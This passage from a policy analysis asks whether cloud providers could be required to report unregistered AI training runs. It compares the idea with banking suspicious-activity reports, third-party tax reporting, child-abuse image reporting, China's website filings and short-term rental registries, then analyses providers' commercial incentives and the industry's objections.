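Banks have to judge suspicion from behaviour that usually has a lawful explanation. A cloud provider looking for unregistered training could apply a narrower test. The law could set a computing total at which the provider must ask the customer for a copy of its notice. If, by a fixed date, the customer had neither produced the notice nor explained why none was due, the provider would have to file a report. This borrows the presumption from Masters, under which an alert is treated as grounds for suspicion until somebody dispels it. But the law should set the total itself, because a provider would have the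 same reason as a wholesaler to choose a high one. Providers cannot see skipped safety evaluations or unlawful training data from outside, so a duty to report them would leave providers guessing, much as banks do.

The number of reports also matters. The provider in the earlier example had 60 rentals large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP, of which six were worth investigating. It might report all 60 for fear of a fine. If a dozen providers of the same size did so, the agency would receive 720 reports, fewer than FinCEN gets in two hours. Large banks say a SAR takes them 21.41 hours. If examining each report took as long, eight officials could get through all 720 in a year. Takáts's problem would hardly arise at that scale, but it would return if legislators lowered the threshold far enough to include thousands of ordinary customers.

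Rare violations would also leave providers with few real cases to learn from. Banks have far more cases, but they still told GAO, for its 2019 report *Bank Secrecy Act*, that they wanted to hear more often whether their reports were useful. FinCEN says it cannot realistically reply to every firm that files. An agency with 720 reports could tell each provider what became of its reports.

Officials looking for unregistered AI developers would depend on cloud providers' reports more heavily than the police depend on suspicious activity reports (SARs). Most financial investigators start with a suspect and search the SARs for that name, but an official looking for an unregistered developer has no name to search for. The reports would have to supply it, so someone who knows enough about AI training to judge them would need to read them as they arrived.

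The agency would also have to protect the reports. A 2026 audit by the Treasury's inspector general, covered by FedScoop, found that FinCEN had not met several legal requirements for handling its data. A leaked SAR can expose a customer to suspicion, while a leaked report on a training run could also show competitors how much computing power a developer has and when its next model is due. Restricting access is safer, but it can keep the reports from people who need them. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* reported that more than 85% of federal law enforcement offices could search the banking database directly, compared with 54% of state offices and 1% of local ones. Reports of unregistered AI training would probably concern only one or two specialised agencies, so hundreds of others would not need access.

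## Duties to report defined facts in tax, hosting and rentals

An employer reports a worker's pay to the tax authority, which compares the figure with the worker's own tax return. The employer does not have to judge whether the worker is cheating. Some duties on web hosts and holiday-rental platforms are similar, because the law specifies a fact, such as a missing registration number, and what the firm must do about it. The measured results are better than those of suspicion reporting in banking, but they depend on the intermediary having the right record to report or an official register to check, and no such register exists for AI training runs.

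### Pay slips and tax returns

The best evidence on matching records comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. Filers did not know about the audits when they filed, so the results show how much people normally evade. A year later, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others put the chance at 50%.

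According to the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, auditors found an evasion rate of 0.3% on income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported, and 37% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the two rates imply that overall evasion was about 2%. The true rate for self-reported income may be higher, since auditors can easily miss cash that left no trace.

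*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (Kleven et al., NBER, 2010) concludes that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat. The experiment does not fully prove this, because it randomly assigned audits rather than third-party reports, and people who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways. Letters about possible audits provide some of the missing evidence. Filers declared more self-reported income after receiving one, and the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit. People evidently respond to the risk of getting caught, which third-party reports increase.

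A simple calculation shows how large that change can be:

expected gain from evasion = (1 − p) × tax saved − p × penalty

Here p is the chance of detection. Suppose someone can save $3,000 in tax by hiding $10,000 of income, and the penalty is 75% of the unpaid tax, or $2,250. If the only risk is a 1% chance of an audit, the expected gain from evasion is about $2,950. If the authority has the employer's figure and a computer compares it with the return, p might be 95%, and the expected gain becomes a loss of about $1,990. Evasion stops being profitable once p passes 57%. The authority can raise p above that level without hiring more auditors, because a computer can compare every return.

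Third-party reporting works only if the third party reports honestly. Employers usually do, partly because they deduct wages from their taxable profits, so a firm that understated its wages would pay more tax. An employer and a worker can still agree on an unrecorded cash wage, which is easier to keep secret in a family restaurant than in a firm with 5,000 employees.

American figures follow the same pattern. The table uses estimates from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), which defines the tax gap as the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time.

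| What the tax authority receives | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---:|
| A third-party report, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| A substantial third-party report, no tax withheld | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| A partial report | Capital gains | 15% |
| Little or no report | Small-business profits | 55% |

The drop from 6% to 1% shows the limits of reporting alone, because an employer that withholds tax has already paid most of the tax the worker owes. Individuals understated their 2022 tax by a projected $381 billion, including $179 billion on income with little or no reporting, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The IRS based these projections largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*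 describes a delay in publishing newer estimates.

Third-party reports are much less effective when they cover only part of a calculation. Ecuador's tax authority told companies that they had declared less revenue than other sources had reported. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that the companies corrected their revenue but also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The authority had no independent record of the costs, so it collected little extra tax.

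Monitoring AI training would face the same difficulty. A cloud provider could report a customer's chip-hours, and a regulator could compare them with the computing the developer declared for its model. A developer that had declared nothing would stand out. But chip-hours are more like a company's revenue than a worker's wage, because the developer can claim that most of them went into trial runs or serving users. To check that claim, the regulator would need a second record, such as the developer's training logs or the provider's classification of each job.

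### Reports of child abuse images

The US duty to report child sexual abuse material resembles cloud monitoring more closely because it concerns what customers keep on a company's machines. Companies must report the material they find, but *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) notes that they do not have to search for it. They send these reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs.

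The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. All but about 170,000 came from companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but only just over 300 did so that year, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. The differences are clearest in NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024), which lists each firm's reports:

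| Firm | Main business | Reports in 2023 |
|---|---|---:|
| Facebook | Social network | 17,838,422 |
| Google | Search, email, video and storage | 1,470,958 |
| Amazon Photos | Photo storage | 25,497 |
| Cloudflare | Delivery and protection of other firms' websites | 10,576 |
| Apple | Devices, messaging and storage | 267 |
| Amazon, apart from services listed separately | Retail and cloud computing | 197 |
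| DigitalOcean | Server rental | 80 |
| Linode | Server rental | 26 |
| OVH US | Server rental | 20 |

DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH US together sent 126 reports of illegal images, about one for every 285,000 from the industry. Their servers could still have held many such images, because a firm that rents out a bare server normally does not look at what the customer stores on it, and a customer that runs a photo-sharing site may file its own reports. Apple and Google both store files for huge numbers of people, yet Google sent more than 5,000 times as many reports, a difference that must be due largely to how much each company searches. A law that required cloud providers to report unregistered training only when they learned of it could produce similar differences, and a regulator could wrongly conclude that a provider's customers were complying when the provider had not checked.

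Hotlines sometimes notify hosts of illegal material. Amazon received 676 such notices in 2025 across its services and confirmed child abuse material in 595 cases. When a notice concerned a customer of Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, the customer resolved the problem without further intervention 91% of the time. Cloud providers could similarly write to AI developers that appear to have missed a registration duty. A letter might be enough if the developer had overlooked the duty, but it would warn a developer that was hiding a training run.

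### How many reports police can use

Companies must report, but federal law does not specify what a report must contain. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence happened, so it could not send them to the right police force. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives details for individual firms. The dating app Grindr included some location information in 35% of its 2024 reports but in only 4% of its 111,000 reports in 2025. At first, more than 90% of the 135,000 reports from the AI company X.AI contained too little information to act on. Police found that over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on were unusable, though they may have been more likely to comment on bad reports.

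Reports that required a judgement about conduct caused particular trouble. In 2024, Congress extended the reporting duty beyond images to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%, which shows that a duty can make firms report information they had previously kept to themselves. But NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports in these two categories, and police could not pursue many of them. Enticement usually takes place in a conversation, which is harder to assess than a copy of a known image, and a single line may mean little without the rest.

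Reports improved after companies were asked for particular details. Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC considered the reporting of all eight significantly improved. Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 old reports with location data and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more. The committee slightly overstates its chairman's role, since its own April announcement shows that X.AI had already resubmitted its reports before the inquiry began. Most of the missing items were ordinary facts, such as a user's name and login address, that a statute could have listed from the start.

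In Germany, many reports never lead to an investigation. BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025) reports that the federal police received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 concerned conduct that is criminal in Germany. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, Holger Münch, the head of the force, said it passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. That is about one case for every 13 tips, though several tips may concern the same case. Some tips did not lead to a case because American and German law define the offence differently. AI thresholds also differ between countries, so a European authority that received reports based on New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss many developers it wanted to know about.

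Firms can report only what they find, so the flow of reports also depends on whether they are allowed to look. In BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* (2026), Münch complains of a gap in detection and reporting in the EU since a temporary exemption from privacy rules lapsed in early April 2026. The exemption had let companies scan private messages voluntarily. The American duty to report did not change.

### Amazon's million reports

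In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found a large amount of suspected child abuse material in data for training AI models, and that investigators could not use its reports to NCMEC (carried in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, 2026). Amazon conceded that it lacked the data for an actionable report. It had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

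The complaint was correct. Senate Judiciary Committee figures from NCMEC show that police could act on none of the 1.1 million reports, which named no suspect and no location. Wrongly flagged material turned out to be a larger problem than the missing detail. Amazon (2026) told Grassley in April that its staff had since reviewed the 1,098,047 reports and found that only 4,376 concerned real child abuse material. It withdrew the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

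Amazon had filed about 250 false reports for every correct one, even though its software was looking for known images. It had scanned billions of items from the public web. If the number was only two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800. That is far more accurate than any workload classifier researchers have tested, but illegal images were so rare that false reports still far outnumbered correct ones. Human review of each match before filing could have caught the errors, and Amazon now requires it.

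Amazon's reports also distorted public statistics, because they made up almost three quarters of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI in 2025. Readers could easily have concluded from the total that people were using AI to make abusive images on that scale, but Amazon's reports came from cleaning its training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford CIS, thought this impression was unfair to Amazon and unhelpful to anyone trying to choose a safe AI product. NCMEC now lists Amazon's reports separately.

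Amazon was acting here as an AI developer with its own data, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would find among its cloud customers. It is stronger evidence that firms other than banks also file defensively, and can do so even when they are looking for something as definite as a match with a known image.

### Website filings in China

China does not rely on hosting firms to recognise an illegal website. Under rules that took effect in 2005, a firm may not provide hosting in mainland China to a website that has not completed an official filing. The check works like this:

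1. The owner rents a server and gives the hosting firm the website's domain name and proof of the owner's identity.
2. The hosting firm checks the documents and passes them to the communications authority of the province.
3. The authority reviews the filing and issues a number, which the owner must display on the home page.
4. If visitors try to reach a domain name without a filing on one of the firm's servers, the firm blocks the connection.

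The domain name makes the last step easy. Each website has a different one, and visitors' browsers normally send it when they connect, so the hosting firm can compare it with the register without reading the website or deciding whether its content is legal.

The number of websites in China fell sharply after the government tightened enforcement of the filing rule in late 2009. The China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's domain names, counted 1.91 million websites at the end of 2010, down 41% from 3.23 million a year earlier. The filing rule was only one cause of the fall. In the same months, the centre stopped individuals from registering addresses ending in ".cn", and the police were closing pornographic sites.

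Some of the missing websites had probably moved to Hong Kong, where a company can rent a server without filing anything, often from the same Chinese cloud provider. The site may then load more slowly for mainland visitors. There is no official count of how many owners did this. Large companies that depend on fast service in mainland China have little choice but to file, so the rule probably works best on the customers the government could most easily find without it.

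China has since extended register checks to AI services. In the summer of 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told their developers that they lacked the required permit. But China's rules on generative AI apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer can train a model without filing and without its cloud provider checking anything.

### Unregistered rentals in New York

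In 2019, a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City law that would have required rental platforms such as Airbnb to give the city monthly data on every host. A later law, which took effect in September 2023, instead requires anyone who rents out a home for less than 30 days to register with the city, with exceptions for hotels and similar buildings. Platforms must check the registration in the city's electronic system before they process a booking, and they may not take a fee for an unregistered rental. They can be fined for breaking these rules, which gives them a reason to check.

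American courts have been more willing to uphold this kind of duty than bulk reporting. In HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar rule in California. The platforms argued that the city was making them police what hosts wrote in their advertisements. The court answered that the platforms only had to check requested bookings against the city's register and could leave the advertisements alone.

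Inside Airbnb, a project that collects Airbnb's public listings, counted about 22,000 short-term listings in New York City shortly before enforcement began. Enforcement removed more than 80% of them within a few months. Most of these homes could not have qualified, because the city also requires the host to be present and allows no more than two guests.

Thousands of hosts kept their listings but changed the minimum stay to 30 nights, which took them outside the registration rule. AirDNA, a company that analyses rental data, found rising demand in Jersey City and other places across the Hudson River. Journalists found hosts advertising on Facebook and Craigslist, where nobody checked registration numbers, but there is no reliable count of these rentals. The 80% fall therefore measures the change on the platform that had to check registrations, and overstates how many people stopped letting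 their homes to visitors.

San Francisco is a better test of what the platform's check adds, because hosts there had been required to register for about three years before Airbnb had to enforce the rule. Most ignored it. Airbnb then settled a lawsuit by agreeing to remove unregistered hosts by January 2018, and about half of its listings in the city disappeared. Hosts' duty to register had not changed, but they could no longer get bookings through Airbnb without registering.

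New York's register also delayed hosts who were trying to comply. When enforcement began, the city had approved fewer than 300 of the more than 3,000 hosts who had applied. A platform that follows such a rule has to turn away applicants whose paperwork is in order but not yet approved.

### The European version

The EU's Regulation 2024/1028, which has applied since 20 May 2026, is designed to avoid that delay. It does not force any country or city to register short-term rentals, but where registration is required, the host submits a declaration online and automatically receives a unique number. Officials can check the declaration afterwards and suspend the number if the details are wrong.

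Platforms have lighter duties than in New York. They must ask hosts whether registration is required, display the registration numbers hosts give, and check a random selection of those numbers against the official database. They also send the authorities the address, registration number, and number of nights and guests for each rental, normally every month. A city with a limit of, say, 90 nights a year can then add up the nights under one number across all the platforms a host uses, which no single platform could do from its own records.

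The regulation is too recent for a reliable estimate of its effect on listings. The database matters because a platform that only checks whether a host has entered a licence number will accept an invented one. Spain had already run into this problem in May 2025, when its consumer ministry ordered Airbnb to remove more than 65,000 listings, many of which showed no licence number or one that did not match official records.

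### What a register check needs

Before an intermediary can check anything under these rules, a government has to set up a register, give each entry a unique number, and define who must have a number using facts the intermediary holds.

| | Website in China | Rental in New York City | AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Official database of filings | City database | EU notices about models; New York State list of developers |
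| What the number identifies | A domain name | A host and an address | No number exists |
| Who must have one | Any website on a mainland server | Most hosts offering stays under 30 days | Depends on total FLOP, and in New York State also on revenue |
| What the intermediary can see | The domain name | The address and length of stay | The customer's name, chips and hours |

The existing AI duties fall short on all three. A cloud provider cannot use New York State's list or the European Commission's to determine whether a run in progress is missing a notice, and a run has no number to look up. The provider also cannot apply a threshold in total FLOP to a customer that has just signed a contract, because the total depends on what the customer does later.

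The last problem is the hardest. A rental platform can check whether a flat is in New York and whether a stay lasts 30 nights or fewer, but a training run has no equivalent of an address. Legislators could base the provider's check on chip-hours instead of FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers and half as many with 8-bit numbers. The law could therefore require any customer renting more than 3.5 million H100-hours in a year to give a registration number or declare in writing that it does not need one. The provider could apply that rule using its billing records, without a classifier.

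### A number for the start-up's model

In the earlier example, a start-up rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, without notifying anyone. The provider would see from the order that the start-up was above the limit and would ask for a registration number before switching on the machines. If the Commission issued these numbers automatically online, as EU countries do for holiday flats, the start-up would enter its name, its providers and the amount of computing it expected to use, and receive a number the same day. The provider would check with the Commission's system that the number belonged to the start-up, then report the chip-hours under that number each month.

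Issuing the number quickly matters much more here than for a flat. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle H100s cost $480,000 a day. If the start-up had to wait four weeks for an official to approve its application, it would lose about $13.4 million, almost as much as the whole rental. A government that wanted to examine developers before they trained would have to take applications well before the chips became available.

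The start-up could instead declare that it needs no number because it will stop at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider would accept the declaration and send it to the Commission with the monthly totals, without having to decide whether it was true. The Commission could then compare the two records, much as a tax authority does. A false written declaration would also be easier to prove than a failure to send a notice.

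A shared number would also help in the earlier example of a run split between two providers. Each would bill about 4.2 million H100-hours and have to ask for a number, and the Commission could add up the totals reported under that number. But if the developer split the run equally among three providers, each would bill only 2.8 million hours, and none would have to ask. Catching this would require a lower limit, and providers would then have to question many more customers that were only serving models or running scientific software.

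Developers could avoid the rule, as hosts in New York did by switching to 30-night stays. Some would keep each rental just under the limit, and others would rent in a country without the rule. Honest developers with modest plans might also stay under the limit to avoid paperwork, so a cluster of rentals at 3.4 million hours would not prove that anyone was hiding a large model. The authority could still use the cluster to decide where to look, if it could see rentals slightly below the limit.

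A registration number could also help with some noncompliant workloads, even though the provider cannot see that a safety test is missing. The EU's rental rules let officials suspend a host's number and order platforms to remove the listing, and the platforms do not have to investigate why. Similarly, an AI regulator that found a missing test could suspend the model's number, and every provider that checked the register would know to stop serving the model. The regulator would have to discover the breach itself, from the developer's documents, an inspection or a whistleblower. It would also have to link the number to the finished model, perhaps by a fingerprint of the model's weights. Otherwise, a developer could serve a suspended model under another model's valid number.

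## The provider's commercial interests

A cloud provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, and the largest AI customers are worth more to it than most fines. A provider will therefore report reliably only if somebody can check whether it has left anything out, or if it could lose something more valuable than the contract. For many providers outside the United States, their supply of Nvidia chips is worth more than the contract.

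### When an intermediary makes a good gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it. He defined gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who will not sign false accounts is an example. Kraakman expected gatekeeper liability to work under four conditions:

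1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter enough of it.
2. Gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties on AI developers vary widely. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any firm that has to register. The legislature could raise that penalty, so its size is a poor argument for involving cloud providers. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That should deter a large company with a European business, but it may not deter a developer that has few assets or does not expect the Commission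 to find it.

Cloud providers have little commercial reason to look for unregistered or noncompliant AI workloads. They already look for stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts because they lose money on them, but a developer with an unregistered model pays its bills like any other customer.

A bigger problem is that a provider can switch off only its own machines. A noncompliant customer may still be able to buy chips, rent computing power abroad or divide the work among several firms. A customer with something to hide will also look for the provider that asks the fewest questions, as the money launderer who chose TD Bank did.

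Cloud providers can easily detect violations if the law covers only chip-hours, but not if it covers safety tests. They therefore come closest to meeting Kraakman's conditions when a little-known developer rents enough chips for a large training run.

Kraakman's gatekeepers withhold their cooperation from wrongdoers, whereas a cloud provider with only a reporting duty could report a customer and keep serving it. Obeying this duty would cost the provider less than obeying a duty to refuse service, provided that the customer stays.

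### What silence has to cost

A provider that cares only about profit will report a customer when

chance of being caught silent × penalty > expected lost margin + cost of reporting

Suppose a contract has a margin of $40 million (the customer's payments minus the cost of serving it), the customer has a 50% chance of leaving if the provider reports it, and the investigation and legal work cost $1 million. If the provider stays silent, the authorities have a 5% chance of catching the provider.

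expected lost margin = 0.5 × $40 million = $20 million

total cost of reporting = $20 million + $1 million = $21 million

penalty needed = $21 million ÷ 0.05 = $420 million

In the example, the provider will report only if the penalty is above $420 million. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include cloud and web-hosting firms, put civil liability under the 2024 proposal at up to $250,000 per violation. The emergency-powers statute behind the proposal also allows a penalty of twice the value of the transaction, if that is higher. If the $40 million margin came from a $100 million contract, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, less than half of the $420 million threshold. Wilful violations can also be crimes, which may worry managers more than a fine that shareholders pay.

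Delay weakens a penalty further. A firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a $420 million fine in ten years as a cost of about $162 million today. The authorities would have to threaten a fine of nearly $1.1 billion in ten years to match the effect of an immediate $420 million fine. A regulator also cannot take more than a firm has, so a $420 million fine would not deter a provider with $100 million in assets much more than a $100 million fine would.

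Legislators have other ways to change the result:

| Change to the example | Chance that the client leaves | Cost of reporting | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | $1.0 million | 5% | $420 million |
| Regular audits | 50% | $1.0 million | 25% | $84 million |
| Safe harbour from customers' lawsuits | 50% | $0.4 million | 5% | $408 million |
| Same duty on all competitors | 10% | $1.0 million | 5% | $100 million |
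| All three | 10% | $0.4 million | 25% | $17.6 million |

Audits have the largest effect in this example. An auditor can compare a provider's bills with its reports, so a large customer missing from the reports would stand out.

Protection from lawsuits barely changes the result, because the provider's main worry is losing the client. A different safe harbour could exempt providers from penalties for violations they missed, as long as they had followed a set procedure. Heavy fines can push providers to report everyone, and this exemption would reduce that pressure. But the procedure would have to be demanding, or providers could use it to avoid liability without finding any violations.

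If every provider has the same duty to report, a customer gains less by leaving, because the next provider would have to file the same report. This works only if the authorities enforce the duty evenly. If one provider can safely ignore it, customers with something to hide will move to that provider. If the duty applied only to American providers, any customer that could rent abroad would still be likely to leave.

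### Who pays the auditor

Audits are much less useful if the provider chooses and pays its auditor. According to *Compliance Gatekeepers*, the corporate insiders who buy outside compliance checks may not want a checker who stops their company from profiting by skirting the rules.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way around this problem. State rules required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for 233 plants, which they selected at random from a group of 473. The other 240 kept the old system. The new system had four parts:

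1. Each plant received an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system reported higher readings and were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

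Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the others, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest reductions. Because Duflo and her colleagues chose the plants at random, this is strong evidence that the new system worked. But they changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

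A government could use the same design to audit cloud providers. Suppose a dozen providers have 60 large rentals apiece, worth $14 million each, or about $10.1 billion in total. If independent auditors rechecked one rental in ten at an assumed cost of $50,000 each, the 72 audits would cost $3.6 million. A levy of about 0.04% on all the rentals would pay for them.

This would not remove the provider's own conflict of interest. An auditor in Gujarat who reported the truth risked losing one plant's fee, while a cloud provider that reports a customer can lose a contract worth millions. A government could randomly assign auditors to providers, but it could hardly assign customers to providers that way.

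### A few very large customers

Some cloud providers depend heavily on a few customers. CoreWeave's share prospectus shows that 62% of the company's 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. Even Microsoft, a much larger provider, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue, or roughly $281 billion, which is far more than any plausible fine for a missing report.

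A very large customer cannot switch providers quickly. It may have signed a contract for several years, and few competitors have hundreds of thousands of chips to spare. It can more easily punish a provider by giving its next contract to a competitor.

The provider's loss also depends on how scarce chips are. If a start-up cancelled its rental of 10,000 H100s and another customer took over the chips two weeks later, the provider would lose about $6.7 million in revenue. With the same 50% chance of departure, $1 million in costs and 5% chance of being caught, the penalty needed would fall to about $87 million. Providers therefore lose less by reporting customers during a shortage and have more reason to stay silent when they have empty data centres to fill.

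### Investors and rivals

Several cloud providers also own stakes in their customers. In October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court filings reported by The New York Times showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025.

If a report to a regulator delayed OpenAI's next model and reduced the value of Microsoft's stake by 1%, Microsoft would lose $1.35 billion. Adding that to the $21 million in the earlier example raises the penalty needed from $420 million to about $27 billion. But regulators already watch OpenAI closely, and Microsoft would also suffer if a serious breach became public later. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect how hard a provider presses a familiar partner about a missing safety step than whether it conceals an entire training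 run.

Chip sellers also have financial ties to their customers. Network World's *Nvidia* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia and six financial partners were creating a $500 billion pool to help customers, including AI developers and cloud providers, buy its chips on credit. A seller that helps finance a purchase has an interest in the buyer's revenue as well as in the sale.

Competition can have the opposite effect. Google trains its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, so it could gain if an investigation delayed an Anthropic model. A cloud provider in that position might report a rival on thin evidence, or use its records to work out when the rival will release its next model. If the law required a report at a fixed number of chip-hours, a provider would have less room to protect a partner or harass a competitor. The law should also bar staff who prepare the reports from sharing them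 with the provider's own AI researchers.

### Industry's objections in 2024

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered far more than large AI customers, and much of the opposition was to this breadth. The department estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. In response, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey of global banks in which one customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. It also cited a member's estimate that a small provider would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

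The total cost depends on the number of checks as well as the cost of each one. The department's low estimate was 25 affected providers, and it assumed that each would open 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year. At 1,000 accounts each, those providers would together spend about $1 million a year if a check cost $39, and $112.5 million if it cost $4,500. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought that the proposal's vague definition of IaaS could cover many more firms, and pointed to more than 17,000 businesses in the closest census category.

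A duty limited to very large AI rentals would avoid most of this cost. A dozen providers with 60 such customers each could check all 720 for a total of $3.2 million, even at the highest bank price. Delay would be a greater problem. Idle chips are so expensive that a provider would have to finish checking a customer before the chips became available, even if the check took 31 days.

A threshold would also address much of the complaint about small providers. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that identity checks would be prohibitively expensive for small firms and new entrants, and asked for requirements that varied with a provider's size, products and risk. If the law applied only to customers that use more than 3.5 million H100-hours a year, a provider with fewer than 400 H100s would be too small to have such a customer.

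The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also went too far in claiming that providers have no means of monitoring customers' workloads and cannot know when someone is training a model. In the same comments, it describes providers that use automated tools to analyse metadata and compare an account's use with its past behaviour. Such data can also help to identify training. But the coalition was right that a firm that rents out servers may have nobody qualified to judge whether a model could help hackers, a judgement the proposal would have required. It wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's written statement about its model, and a registration scheme could also use such a statement.

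Both groups predicted that customers would move to foreign providers. According to Voci, foreign IaaS firms generally do not verify identities, and the industry has no international standards like those in banking. He also feared that European customers would see the checks as a new form of American surveillance. The November 2026 export rule has since weakened the argument about foreign competitors, because data centres abroad now need to check who owns their customers to keep buying advanced American chips. But the rule does not make them report workloads, so a duty to report workloads that applied only in the United States would still give some customers a reason to leave.

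The critics had stronger evidence that the proposal would do little to stop hackers. In 2023, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American servers. The committee consists of industry executives, who have an interest in the answer, but their reasoning is plausible. A hacker can rent a server briefly under a stolen identity and then abandon it. An AI developer that wants 10,000 chips for a month has to negotiate with a sales team and pay millions of dollars, which makes a false identity harder to maintain.

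Voci also warned that small firms may avoid looking for abuse because what they find could create legal and reputational problems, which is a reason to protect firms that do look.

Without a final rule, the department did not have to formally answer these comments, but some replies had already come from outside government. In 2023, the newsletter Interconnected argued that most of the largest cloud providers already serve banks and are used to demanding audits. It also predicted that start-ups would benefit if cloud providers took over some customer vetting. This reply was reasonable for Amazon or Microsoft, but less so for the smaller firms that the coalition mostly represents.

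### Why a provider might want the duty

Interconnected also gave a reason for large providers to welcome regulation. A $1 million compliance programme would take 5% of revenue at a provider earning $20 million a year, but 0.005% at one earning $20 billion. The newsletter noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted identity checks in the cloud, and warned that the rules could strengthen dominant firms. A regulator can benefit from large providers' support, but should expect them to prefer rules with high fixed costs.

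Government contracts give large providers another reason to comply. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a US military cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, and the government can bar companies from new contracts for serious misconduct. A small provider with no government customers would not have this incentive.

A company can also lose access to chips. Suppose the provider in the earlier example expects to earn $500 million in margin from future chip deliveries, and would lose those deliveries if the seller discovered that it had kept silent. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $25 million. That exceeds the $21 million cost of reporting, so the provider would report even without a fine.

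### Nvidia's conditions

Nvidia now uses access to its chips in a similar way, but to control where the chips are and which countries' companies use them, not to find unregistered models. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them prove to BIS which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said that it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and was applying the new remote-access rules worldwide.

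Nvidia had its own reasons to act. It made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that described the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia had already told chip buyers that serving Chinese clients could create legal risk for both the buyers and Nvidia.

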